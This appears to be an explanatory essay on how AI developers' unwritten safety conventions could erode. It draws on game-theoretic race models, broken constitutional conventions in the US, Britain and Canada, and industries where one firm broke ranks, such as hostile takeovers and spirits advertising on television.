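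A weaker team can therefore win by being less careful. A team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.9 scores −0.2. A rival with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.4 scores 0.1 and wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

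When nobody knows any team's capability, a team that cuts its safety, s, by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so the cut gains it εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both equal to 1, that risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

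The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following risks of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity increase the risk in these cases. So does more information, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When every capability is public, the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. If e = 1 and the second team is 0.1 behind, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1. A leader that didn't know how close its rival was would be more careful.

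Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Safety falls in this race even though no team breaks a norm. The teams all have the same preferences and respond sensibly to one another. Armstrong and colleagues describe how each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others until none wants to go further. Adding a competitor makes the race more dangerous in most cases, even if the newcomer is no more reckless than the rest. The model therefore supports the rival explanation, that established developers can weaken a practice by themselves, at least as well as it supports blaming a norm-breaker.

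*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of companies. It shows that when more firms share an industry, more of a fixed pool of resources goes towards speed.

### When companies can respond to each other

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, so unlike real developers, they can't slow down and wait to see whether the others do the same. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so."

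In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh started from that remark and modelled two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. The leading firm's progress risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk ends once both have stopped. If each firm knows the other is rational and can see immediately when it stops, both stop by a definite point. Beyond that point, a firm would rather stop than race alone, so whichever stops first can count on the other to follow.

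Fudenberg and Koh then allowed for a "crazy type" of firm that never stops, and assumed that news of a stop arrives late. The crazy type is the closest thing in these models to a determined norm-breaker, and the mere suspicion of one does damage. Suppose that the firms would like to stop at once if they could trust each other. The result depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other is rational:

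- With low trust, both firms race until disaster strikes, even if both are in fact rational.
- With medium trust, both stopping at once and both racing for ever are stable outcomes.
- With high trust, rational firms usually stop, and the chance that two of them race for ever shrinks as trust grows.

In the paper's numerical example, if news takes two units of time to arrive on average, the boundaries between these cases are at about a 9% and a 17% chance that the rival is rational. They are this low because the danger is extreme, with a race lasting only one unit of time on average before disaster. If the danger were smaller, the firms would need to be more confident that the rival is rational.

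Faster news doesn't always help firms stop together. A firm that stops first loses less, because a rational rival follows sooner. But a firm also loses less by racing on until its rival has stopped, which undermines a plan to stop together. In the same illustration, if each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being rational, they can stop together when news takes on average at least 2.3 units of time or less than 0.6, but not when it takes between 0.6 and 2.3.

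In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the firms can slow down and speed up again. The model adds a safety threshold that advances steadily as research and institutions improve, and risk appears only when the leading firm goes beyond it. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, it is no longer an equilibrium for each firm to race no matter what the other does, because at least one would gain by changing course. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms may settle into either racing or keeping pace with the safety threshold.

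In one of their examples of the middle case, a firm that always races gives its rival a reason to race too. Two firms that start level each earn 0.40, relative to their initial profit, if they pace themselves, and about 0.34 if both race. A leader whose rival always races earns 0.3448 by racing too and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. The difference is tiny, but it is enough to make a profit-seeking firm race. If the danger were somewhat greater, the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even though its rival never does.

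A grim trigger can maintain pacing in this model, as in the simple repeated game, but hidden progress weakens it. A firm that races in secret builds a lead before its rival notices, and because neither can go faster than full speed, the rival never catches up if the firm keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who follow a company's internal models, as METR has done, could help rivals notice sooner. Learning early that a rival has stopped holding back is useful, which is consistent with Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous because that finding concerns a company learning that a rival is close behind it.

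*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that players race however large the catastrophe is. One possible reason is that a company suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, so letting a rival go first doesn't protect it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can protect a firm when it leads the other firm to slow down.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants raced under fixed rules, choosing between safe and unsafe development, while the researchers varied how risky the unsafe choice was. Falling behind drove the unsafe choices. This suggests that a breach does the most damage when it puts the breaker ahead. But the risk in the experiment fell on the person who took it, whereas an AI disaster would also harm people who had been careful.

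### What makes cooperation easier

In 2019 three researchers then at OpenAI asked how companies might avoid a race to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, considered two companies that each choose whether to develop AI responsibly. Let p be the probability that the other company cooperates, a the payoff if both do, b the payoff to a company that cooperates alone, c the payoff to one that defects alone, and d* the payoff if neither cooperates. Cooperating is rational if

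p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d*.

Askell and colleagues infer from this condition that cooperation is easier when the companies trust each other (p is high), gain a lot if they all cooperate (a is high), lose little if they cooperate alone (b is not too low), gain little by exploiting the other's cooperation (c is low), and would all suffer if nobody cooperated (d* is low).

Suppose that a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d* = 1. In a single round, no amount of trust is enough to make cooperating worthwhile, because defecting has the higher payoff whatever the other company does. If customers or regulators penalise a company that cuts corners alone, so that c falls to 2, cooperating is the better choice whenever p is above one half. If a company that cooperates alone also gets some reward, such as contracts with cautious customers, so that b rises to 0.5, p only has to exceed one third. Changes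 in the payoffs can therefore make up for a lack of trust.

Askell and colleagues point out that a company that visibly trusts another gives it a reason to trust in return, and that distrust spreads in the same way. They see some value in forgiveness, since otherwise a single mistake or misunderstanding could start a cycle of retaliation. A grim trigger, the least forgiving strategy, deters deliberate cheating well, but one accident ends cooperation permanently.

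### Conditions for survival

Taken together, the models suggest that a convention is more likely to survive a norm-breaker under four conditions:

1. Other developers can see a breach soon after it happens.
2. They can punish the breaker without giving up the practice themselves.
3. Few companies can enter the field.
4. The breaker gains little from the breach.

AI safety practices differ in how well they meet the first condition. Anyone can notice when a company releases a model without a system card. Skipped or hurried testing is much harder to see from outside, especially when the company uses the model only internally. But learning of a breach early doesn't help if the only available response is to do the same.

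That makes the second condition important. In the repeated game, companies punish a cheat by abandoning restraint, which also harms them and the public. A narrower punishment would leave the practice in place. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could stop sending warnings to a member that shared nothing in return, and customers, researchers or governments could refuse to deal with a careless developer. Companies that agree on a penalty take a legal risk, because American courts have sometimes condemned group boycotts of a competitor.

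Outside enforcers can lose interest too. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives* (Polyak and Zdyrski, 2026) models drug companies, the regulators who inspect them and a watchful public. Regulators gain from inspecting only while enough companies are breaking the rules. When most comply, inspections fall, cheating spreads and inspections rise again. Without public scrutiny, this cycle keeps repeating. Polyak and Zdyrski fitted the model to data from only eight dates, so the mechanism is more useful than their figures. It implies that a widely followed practice may be vulnerable because nobody has needed to enforce it recently.

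New entrants matter for a different reason in each model. In the repeated game, each entrant that doesn't comply makes restraint less valuable to the others. In Granovetter's model, a newcomer may have a threshold of zero or fill a gap between thresholds that would have stopped a cascade. In the race, a newcomer usually increases the risk even if it behaves like everyone else. High computing costs limit the number of frontier developers, but they don't stop an established company from changing its mind or its leadership.

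As for the fourth condition, if customers or regulators reduced the gain from cheating so that T in the original repeated game fell from 5 to 4, companies would need a d of only 0.33 to keep the practice. It is uncertain whether AI companies gain much by being early. Askell and colleagues list advantages of moving first, such as winning customers who find it costly to switch, but acknowledge that later entrants often do better by learning from the leader's research and mistakes. If a company gained nothing by breaking a practice, its rivals would have little reason to follow.

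### What the models leave out

Every model described here treats companies as weighing costs and benefits, and none includes the belief that a rule is right. Pettit's definition of a norm, by contrast, depends on people's approval and disapproval. A company whose staff believe in testing might react to a rival's breach by testing more carefully and criticising the rival in public. Or it might lose faith in the rule after seeing that the rival suffered no consequences. Granovetter's model could describe either reaction as a change in thresholds, but he deliberately didn't try to explain where people's preferences come from. Historical breaches are a better guide to how belief in a rule changes after someone breaks it.

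The simple version of his model also assumes that nobody who joins the riot ever leaves it, but companies can resume a practice and governments can make it compulsory. A cascade that ended in a new law would look like a complete collapse in the model, even though the practice might end up stronger.

The repeated game also assumes that everyone can tell compliance from cheating. Askell and colleagues make the same simplification in their own analysis, but they acknowledge that companies can cooperate to different degrees, defect without meaning to, and disagree about whether someone has kept an agreement. For example, other developers could reasonably have seen OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a system card as either a breach or a fair exception.

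If the other companies respond to every possible breach, they may destroy a convention over a misunderstanding, but responding only to obvious ones would let a company shorten its testing by a few days at each release without ever provoking a response.

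## How have constitutional conventions broken down?

Politicians often depart from an unwritten rule in small steps while claiming to keep it, much as an AI company might shorten its testing by a few days at each release. The American law professors Josh Chafetz and David Pozen think such departures weaken constitutional norms more often than open defiance does. They use "constitutional norms" to mean roughly what British lawyers call constitutional conventions.

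### How a norm gives way

Chafetz and Pozen illustrate destruction with President Franklin Roosevelt, who ignored the tradition that presidents serve no more than two terms.

Their example of decomposition, which they take from the law professor Daphna Renan, is less dramatic. The Office of Legal Counsel, part of the US Justice Department, used to settle legal questions for the whole executive branch in formal written opinions. Over about a decade, the White House and government agencies came to rely more on informal groups of lawyers from several agencies, though nobody decided to abandon the old method.

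Law can displace a convention. In the early 1970s, during President Nixon's conflicts with the press, the Justice Department turned its habit of limiting subpoenas to journalists into written guidelines. It may have done so to avoid stricter limits from Congress or the courts.

A norm can give way on three points:

1. **What it requires.** Since the failure of Roosevelt's 1937 plan to add up to six justices to the Supreme Court, many Americans have assumed that a norm forbids "court packing". They disagree about whether it also forbids enlarging the lower federal courts.
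2. **Whom it covers.** A norm against White House interference in criminal investigations restrains fewer people if fewer officials count as part of the White House.
3. **When it may be overridden.** President Obama became more willing to stretch his powers on the theory that unprecedented obstruction by Republicans in Congress justified it. An AI company that loosens a safety promise because of a rival's conduct argues in a similar way.

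People's interpretation of laws also shifts. For example, drivers may come to read a speed limit of 55 as permission to drive at up to 70 if they are careful. But a court can settle whom a law covers. American officials also fairly often say they are setting a norm aside because circumstances have changed, while they almost never admit to doing this with the Constitution.

Breaking a norm attracts disapproval, so politicians describe their conduct as consistent with past practice, while their opponents call it unprecedented. Both sides can usually find precedents, and there is seldom a judge to decide between them. Chafetz and Pozen think this is why clear cases of a norm being destroyed are rare, and why writers on the subject keep returning to Roosevelt.

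### Why quiet revision can be worse

Chafetz and Pozen argue that gradually reinterpreting a norm worth keeping often does more harm than openly defying it. A politician who flouts a norm attracts attention and has to justify doing so. Journalists, protesters, courts and legislators can then respond, sometimes by writing the norm into law. A politician who reinterprets the norm denies that anything has changed, so opponents find it harder to rally support.

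The argument depends on working elections, a strong press and civil society, and no single institution holding all the power. Even then, defiance can succeed if it happens often enough, and partisan loyalty may weaken the reaction. Chafetz and Pozen also acknowledge that open defiance becomes more dangerous if critics decide it is the lesser danger and stop resisting it.

In 2018, Chafetz and Pozen applied the argument to Donald Trump's first presidency and thought that many of the norms he attacked might end up stronger. Courts had blocked or narrowed several of his immigration policies, Congress had passed sanctions on Russia almost unanimously, and donations to campaigning groups had risen. Chafetz and Pozen worried more about slower changes in Congress and the states, such as declining respect for official experts and growing use of threats to default on the national debt.

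Chafetz and Pozen's forecast now looks too hopeful. In January 2021 a mob stormed the Capitol to try to overturn Trump's election defeat, and in 2024 voters returned him to office. Chafetz and Pozen had acknowledged that his re-election might upend some norms. Their general argument still holds, but only if the public punishes those who break norms, which they could not guarantee.

### Roosevelt and the two-term limit

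George Washington left the presidency after two terms in 1797, and later generations came to treat his example as a rule. Theodore Roosevelt ran again in 1912, after a term out of office, and lost. He had already served most of William McKinley's second term and one full term of his own, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the rule covered him.

Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940, with Europe at war, and a fourth in 1944. His opponent in 1940, Wendell Willkie, insisted that a third term would permanently end the two-term norm. But Americans could have concluded that the norm had an exception for emergencies, in which case Roosevelt would have decomposed it instead of destroying it. Chafetz and Pozen say his third term counts as destruction today partly because people later agreed to see it that way.

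Voters did not punish Roosevelt for breaking the convention. After he died in 1945, Republicans won control of Congress and responded by proposing the Twenty-Second Amendment, which the states ratified in 1951. It bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Someone who has served more than two years of another president's term can be elected only once, which settled one of the questions Theodore Roosevelt had raised.

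Gould (2021), in *Codifying Constitutional Norms*, explains why laws that codify these norms are hard to pass. Before a breach, defining the norm seems unnecessary. During a breach, a political party usually benefits from it and can block a law against it. Afterwards the obstacles are smaller, but people may have lost interest. The Twenty-Second Amendment avoided a conflict with the sitting president, Harry Truman, by exempting him.

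Gould also warns that a written rule may seem to permit whatever it leaves out. The amendment limits how often a person can be elected, so lawyers have argued about whether a two-term president could become vice president and then succeed to the presidency.

Lawmakers do not automatically write a convention into law after someone breaks it. Trump's first term prompted proposals to protect the Justice Department's independence, regulate pardons and restrict presidents' financial conflicts of interest. Some would have faced constitutional objections, since the courts might decide that Congress cannot shield prosecutors from the president.

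### The Lords and the 1909 budget

In Britain the elected House of Commons controlled taxation. The House of Lords, most of whose members had inherited their seats, had the legal power to reject a budget but by convention did not use it. The convention came under strain in 1860, when the Lords blocked the repeal of a tax on paper. The next year William Gladstone, then in charge of the budget, put all the year's tax changes into one bill, so the Lords could no longer reject one without rejecting them all.

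In 1909 David Lloyd George proposed higher taxes on large incomes and new taxes on land to pay for old-age pensions and battleships. The Lords rejected his budget that November by 350 votes to 75. Their leaders said that the land taxes made this more than an ordinary budget, and that they were only asking for voters to have a say first. They did not claim a general right to control taxation.

The Commons declared that the Lords had breached the constitution, and the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, called an election. He lost his majority but stayed in power with Irish and Labour support, and the Lords passed the budget in April 1910. By then the government wanted to limit the Lords' powers permanently. It fought a second election that December, and the King agreed to appoint enough new members to the Lords to outvote the opposition if necessary. Facing that threat, the Lords passed the Parliament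 Act in August 1911 by 131 votes to 114.

The Act let bills concerned only with money become law after a month without the Lords' consent. It also replaced their veto over most other bills with a power to delay them for about two years. After breaking a convention about taxation, the Lords had lost much of their power over other legislation too. But the law that replaced the convention passed only because the King was willing to use an exceptional power.

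### The filibuster

A filibuster is an attempt by US senators to block a measure by prolonging debate. Whittington considers it similar to a norm even though the Senate's rules entrench it. No written rule required senators to use it sparingly, but for most of the Senate's history they treated it as a last resort.

The norm of restraint in using the filibuster eroded gradually rather than through a single breach. In the early 1970s Senate leaders began to let other business continue during a filibuster, so senators who obstructed one bill no longer stopped the whole chamber. The parties also became better organised, which made the filibuster more useful to the minority. Motions to end debate rose from seven in 1969–70 to 139 in 2007–08. These figures are only a rough measure of obstruction, because leaders can file such motions unnecessarily, as Republicans accused the Democratic majority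 leader of doing in 2012.

Senators from both parties continued to denounce "excessive" filibusters while filibustering more. Chafetz and Pozen consider this a decomposition of the norm's content because senators kept changing what counted as excessive.

Both parties reacted by restricting the filibuster when they held the majority. In 2013 Democrats changed Senate practice so that a simple majority could end debate on most nominations, and in 2017 Republicans extended this to the Supreme Court. These changes removed the filibuster where it obstructed the majority most, but they did not restore the old restraint. The 60-vote requirement for ordinary legislation stayed in place, and the minority continued to use the filibuster there.

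Tamir (2021), in *Constitutional Norm Entrepreneuring*, lists "drift" among the explanations for such changes. Political scientists use the term when a rule stays the same but its effects change with its surroundings. Tamir also argues that some norms return after a period of neglect. Chafetz and Pozen similarly note that the amount of obstruction senators consider acceptable has risen and fallen throughout American history. They don't think a departure from the previous generation's habits is alarming in itself.

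### The 2019 prorogation and the "good chap" theory

Prorogation ends a session of the British Parliament. Until the next session opens, neither House can meet, pass laws or question ministers. The monarch orders it on the prime minister's advice. Prorogation had been a formality for more than a century, and it was short by established practice.

In August 2019 Boris Johnson advised the Queen to prorogue Parliament for up to 34 days, shortly before Britain was due to leave the European Union on 31 October. The documents behind the decision appear in the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Miller) v The Prime Minister* (2019). An adviser told Johnson that prorogation usually lasted less than ten days, but that most of the lost time would fall in the break for party conferences. Johnson wrote that he saw nothing "especially shocking" in the plan and called the September session a "rigmarole".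 He told the Cabinet about the prorogation after advising the Queen, and said Brexit was not the reason.

Parliament returned on 3 September, before the prorogation began, and within a week passed a law that could force Johnson to ask for a later exit date. Opponents also went to court. The High Court in London decided that the matter was political, but Scotland's highest civil court found that Johnson had meant to avoid scrutiny. On 24 September eleven justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled the prorogation unlawful.

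The justices relied on parliamentary sovereignty rather than simply enforcing the convention that prorogations are short. They reasoned that Parliament could not be sovereign if a prime minister could suspend it for as long as he liked. A prorogation is therefore unlawful if, without reasonable justification, it prevents Parliament from doing its work, whatever the motive. Johnson's prorogation had removed five of the eight weeks before exit day, and the government gave no reason for needing so long when four to six days were normal. The Court declared that Parliament had never been prorogued, and in October Johnson prorogued it again for less than a week.

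Johnson presented his decision as routine, as people do when they decompose a norm, but it provoked the kind of backlash that Chafetz and Pozen expect after open defiance. The decision was a single public step, taken with an urgent deadline approaching. The backlash to a breach may depend more on how visible it is than on how the person responsible describes it.

Another convention, that the Queen must accept the prime minister's advice, made this breach easier. Everyone in the case assumed that it bound her, so only Johnson could protect Parliament's interests when the decision was made.

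The historian Peter Hennessy calls this reliance on a leader's self-restraint the "good chap" theory of government. Blick and Hennessy describe good chaps as politicians "knowing what the unwritten rules are and wanting to adhere to them", even when doing so hurts their policies, party or career. The theory can fail when an outsider does not know the rules or an ambitious insider does not want to follow them.

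Blick and Hennessy, in *Good Chaps No More?*, published after the prorogation, concluded that Britain could no longer take such behaviour for granted. They wanted a new constitutional settlement, agreed across parties with help from the public, and suggested starting with a royal commission or a citizens' convention. They were still pessimistic in a later book. A 2025 review of that book, Public Law for Everyone's *Could it happen here?*, quotes their description of Johnson as "a one-man stress test for the British constitution". They fear that if a prime minister refused to leave office, only the King could remove him, at great risk to the monarchy.

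### A convention that a court recognised but did not enforce

A court can influence a dispute about a convention without enforcing it. In 1980, the British Parliament still had to approve major amendments to Canada's constitution. Pierre Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, wanted to end that requirement and add a charter of rights. When talks with the provinces failed, he decided to ask the British Parliament to make both changes without their agreement.

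According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Patriation Reference*, the Supreme Court of Canada held by seven to two on 28 September 1981 that Trudeau could lawfully proceed alone. The court also held, by six to three, that reducing the provinces' powers without a consensus among them would breach a constitutional convention.

The headnote to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Constitutional Amendment References 1981 (Manitoba, Newfoundland and Quebec)* (1981) explains this split result by saying that courts do not enforce conventions because judges did not make them and they are not law. In a passage quoted in *Resolution to amend the Constitution*, six of the judges said that the penalties for breaking a convention come from other institutions, public opinion and ultimately voters.

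The opinion still changed what happened. Trudeau could legally have gone ahead, but the country's highest court had said that doing so would break a convention. He met the provincial premiers again in November, and all except Quebec's agreed to a compromise. The new constitution took effect in April 1982 with a written procedure for amendments, most of which need the support of at least seven provinces that together have at least half the population. The Court had authoritatively confirmed that the convention existed, which doesn't usually happen in disputes about norms.

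### How should others answer a breach?

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt believe that democracy needs mutual toleration, in which rivals accept each other as legitimate, and forbearance, which means not using a legal power to its limit. *Democracy Is Norm Erosion* (Robin, 2018) quotes an article in which they worried that Democrats were copying Republican tactics, which they called "a dangerous spiral". Democrats had used a filibuster that led to a government shutdown, and some talked of refusing to let Trump fill any Supreme Court vacancy.

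The legal scholar Mark Tushnet argued in a January 2018 post on the blog Balkinization that tit-for-tat is the only reasonable response when opponents break norms, perhaps to establish new ones. He thought that insisting the old norms were still strong would leave the other side "playing the patsy". As a modest example, he suggested that Democratic senators could stop routinely giving the unanimous consent on which much of the Senate's business depends.

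In the repeated game, the threat of retaliation deters cheating only because both players agree about who cheated. Tushnet acknowledged that Republicans would probably say they were already playing tit-for-tat. If each party thinks the other cheated first, retaliation meant to restore cooperation can prolong the conflict. Forbearance also has a weakness, because an opponent who expects no response has little reason to stop cheating.

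Postema (2022) argues in *Constitutional Norms* that the right response to a breach depends on what the breaker is trying to do. An infringer departs from a norm without challenging it, usually because another norm seems more important. An entrepreneur wants to reform or replace the norm. A saboteur wants to destroy the norm or the constitutional system it belongs to. Roosevelt could claim that he was an infringer who put national security first when he sought a third term, whereas a politician who openly campaigned for unlimited terms would be an entrepreneur.

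Postema opposes retaliation even against saboteurs. Gilberto Morbach explains in a Jotwell review that Postema would prefer "a reform that obviates the norm". Postema's example is the US Supreme Court, which some Democrats wanted to enlarge because they believed Republicans had captured it unfairly. He favoured a plan for the Court's cases to be heard by nine judges drawn at random from the 179 active federal appeals judges and the nine justices. Neither party would then gain as much by breaking the norms on appointments.

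A reform of this kind would end the dispute over who broke the convention first, but the party that benefits from the breach can often block it, as Gould found with codification. Postema's distinction is also hard to apply when a breach happens, because a saboteur has good reason to pose as an infringer.

### When breaking a norm is progress

All these responses assume that the norm deserves protection. The political theorist Corey Robin objects that people who worry about norm erosion often don't ask whether it does. Levitsky and Ziblatt had written that conflict over slavery "undermined America's democratic norms" in the 1850s, and they blamed Southern Democrats who treated Republicans as traitors. Robin replies that a country in which some people enslaved others had no real democratic norms to undermine. He argues that the abolitionists and Republicans also broke norms, and were right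 to, because slavery would not have ended if everyone had shown restraint.

Robin calls democracy "a permanent project of norm erosion", though he accepts that breaking some norms does harm. Levitsky and Ziblatt concede part of his case in *How Democracies Die* (2018), acknowledging that cooperation between the parties after the Civil War rested on excluding Black Americans. The remaining disagreement is over whether to start from the danger of escalating conflict, as Levitsky and Ziblatt do, or from whom a norm serves, as Robin does.

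Chafetz and Pozen largely agree with Robin on this point. They say the worst of Trump's breaches were bad because the norms he broke were beneficial, and that being customary does not make a practice good. They add that if a convention looks like a deal among members of a cartel, it is unclear why outsiders should feel bound by it.

That remark also applies to AI companies. In Postema's terms, Z.ai claimed to be an entrepreneur when it presented its release of GLM-5.3's weights as a challenge to restricted access. Whether that claim is a good one depends on who gains from restricted access and how much harm it prevents, not on whether other developers restrict access too.

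### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

All four cases led to a binding rule, although the Senate's new rules did not restore the old restraint and Roosevelt's breach took a decade to produce a law. This rate of recovery may not be typical because, as Chafetz and Pozen point out, open breaches are the ones people notice. A norm that faded without a crisis is less likely to become a famous example.

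The comparison between constitutional conventions and AI safety practices holds best for the visibility of breaches. Researchers at rival companies could criticise xAI over Grok 4 because the missing system card was obvious, but weaker testing may go unnoticed. This point applies even without elections or legislatures, but it requires outsiders who know enough to notice a breach.

Disputes about whom a norm covers are likely to be more common in AI than in government. A country has one president or prime minister at a time, and everyone knows who that is. But any company with enough money, computing power and skill can become a frontier developer, and it may say that it never accepted the existing practices.

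Another difference is that AI developers compete, so one developer's breach can make restraint harder for its rivals. Roosevelt's third term did not make it harder for other politicians to respect the two-term limit. The filibuster is a closer parallel, since each party's use of it gave the other a reason to use it more. The established parties wore down the norm of using it sparingly themselves, without any newcomer. Unlike AI companies, though, the parties take turns in the minority, which gives each some reason to preserve the minority's powers.

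Voters or members of Parliament can remove a leader who breaks a convention, while an AI company's customers can only take their business elsewhere, and they often don't know how the company tests its models. Legislatures can also replace a constitutional convention with a rule that binds everyone the convention covered. For example, the Twenty-Second Amendment's two-term limit applies to every later president. No single legislature governs every AI developer, so a law passed after a breach may leave some of them out.

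Constitutional remedies can also be slow. The Twenty-Second Amendment came just over ten years after Roosevelt's third election, and the Parliament Act came about 21 months after the Lords rejected the budget. The prorogation ruling took four weeks, because courts already had jurisdiction and could hear the case urgently. A remedy as slow as the Parliament Act would come too late to save a head start of three to seven months, and even one as fast as the prorogation ruling could not restore a head start already lost. No court can recall a model's weights from everyone who has downloaded them, whereas the justices could treat Johnson's prorogation as though it had never happened.

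## What happened in other industries when one firm broke ranks?

Competing companies have often followed unwritten rules that lost them business. Leading American banks refused to help with hostile takeovers, distillers did not advertise on radio or television, and large technology companies did not release face search to the public. Scientists agreed not to make genetically edited babies. In each case, someone broke the rule openly or was found out, and the others had to decide whether to keep following it.

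### Hostile takeovers

In a hostile takeover, a buyer tries to acquire a company against its managers' wishes, usually by making an offer directly to the shareholders. Before 1974, the leading American investment banks left advising hostile buyers to less respectable firms. *M&A Titans* (Cole, 2008) describes Wall Street before then as small and conservative, with most firms employing no more than 100 people until the early 1960s. Banks mostly gave merger advice for free to win the better-paid work of selling clients' shares and bonds. Every target of a hostile bid was a possible client, so helping the buyer could cost a bank more than it earned.

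In July 1974 Morgan Stanley, one of the most prestigious of these banks, advised the Canadian nickel producer Inco on an unwelcome offer for ESB, an American battery maker. Inco first offered $28 a share. ESB turned to Goldman Sachs, which found a friendlier bidder, United Aircraft, and Inco had to pay $41 to win. In its 1974 annual report, quoted in Republic of Mining's *Inco Case Study* (2009), Inco called the purchase its first move into a completely new line of business. The battery business did badly and Inco gave it up in the early 1980s, but by then its failure made no difference to the banks.

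Other companies and their bankers followed within a few years. United Aircraft, which had lost the contest for ESB, renamed itself United Technologies and made a hostile bid for Otis Elevator in 1975. The sociologist Hirsch (1986), in *From Ambushes to Golden Parachutes*, called the hostile takeover a "deviant innovation" and divided its spread into three eras. Each era had its own slang, which softened the loss of status for executives whose companies were bought. They also got "golden parachutes", contracts that paid them well if a takeover cost them their jobs.

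According to the SEC Historical Society, the value of corporate acquisitions in the United States rose from $43 billion in 1979 to $246 billion in 1988. Those totals include friendly deals, and much of the growth had causes other than Morgan Stanley's example. Many conglomerates built in the 1960s were worth less than their parts, which made them tempting to break up. Banks also needed new income after fixed commissions on share trading ended in 1975. Hostile bids had been normal in Britain since the 1950s, and American banks would probably have started working on them eventually, but Morgan Stanley's example made it hard to argue that respectable banks did not do so.

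One large bank, Goldman Sachs, held out for years. John Weinberg, who ran it, "famously resisted" advising hostile bidders, according to Euromoney. Goldman could do without that business because companies that feared takeovers paid it to defend them. It kept the policy as a way to attract clients, long after people had stopped expecting banks in general to refuse such work.

Takeover laws did not restore the old restraint either. They made hostile bids slower and more expensive, but were written on the assumption that such bids would continue. The Williams Act of 1968 already required bidders to disclose their plans and give shareholders time to decide, and the SEC Historical Society thinks this helped make takeovers legitimate. Many states later passed laws to protect local companies. Hablutzel and Selmer's *Hostile Corporate Takeovers* traces the contest between federal and state rules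 up to April 1987, when the US Supreme Court upheld Indiana's statute in *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America*.

### Spirits on the air

American distillers kept their advertisements off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948. The Cato Institute describes the radio ban as a concession to people angry about the repeal of Prohibition. Makers of beer and wine, which attracted less hostility, never adopted a similar ban.

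Seagram broke the ban in 1996 by advertising Crown Royal whisky on a cable channel in March and on a local NBC affiliate in Corpus Christi, Texas, in June. The company argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996) that the ban penalised spirits while beer and wine faced no restrictions. Spirits sales had also been falling for 15 years, and the Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* suggested that this might have prompted the breach.

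President Clinton asked the industry to keep the ban, but Seagram added commercials for Chivas Regal on a few independent stations, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*. In October the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, Reed Hundt, called the advertisements "a troubling new development", but the commission licensed broadcasters and did not regulate advertising. The distillers' trade association sided with Seagram. On 7 November 1996, five months after the Corpus Christi broadcast, it abolished the ban for everyone, according to the Minnesota Daily.

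That ended the distillers' convention, but ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox had a separate convention of refusing spirits advertisements. In April 1998 Edgar Bronfman, Seagram's chief executive, predicted that his products would soon be widely advertised on radio and television. The Los Angeles Times (1998) noted that the four networks and most of their affiliates were still refusing, and that Seagram was one of the few distillers advertising on English-language television.

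NBC broke ranks in December 2001 by agreeing with Diageo, the British owner of Smirnoff vodka, to run advertisements about responsible drinking and later ordinary product advertisements. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that two members of Congress responded that they were ready to hold hearings and introduce a law to replace self-regulation. Doctors also criticised the network. NBC cancelled the planned product advertisements on 20 March 2002. Spirits advertisements disappeared from broadcast network television in April, according to *NBC halts liquor ad plan* (2002) in The News Media & The Law.

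Seagram's breach therefore ended the distillers' rule within months but left the networks' rule in place for years. The networks earned large sums from beer advertising and had already lost cigarette advertising to an act of Congress, so they had reason to fear a law that covered more than spirits. Seagram's breach also did not force them to break their own rule, because they could refuse its money. But the networks clearly controlled only part of the audience. Marketing Week's *Prohibition persists on the airwaves of America* reports Diageo's claim that more than 400 stations and cable systems, reaching 67% of households, had carried spirits advertisements within five years. Diageo had an interest in making such advertisements look normal.

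The networks eventually accepted spirits advertisements too. By 2017 the National Football League was allowing a limited number of them during its televised games. No single event like Seagram's breach explains that change, which came after viewers had had two decades to get used to seeing the advertisements elsewhere.

### Face search

A general face-search tool lets someone photograph a stranger and find out who they are. The journalist Kashmir Hill told NPR that Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said in 2011 that the company had built this technology and decided to withhold it (KUNC, 2023). Meta also developed such a tool and did not release it. Hill told the Harvard Gazette (2023) that technology companies "had all agreed" nobody should build an app of this kind. She seems to have meant a shared attitude rather than a signed pact.

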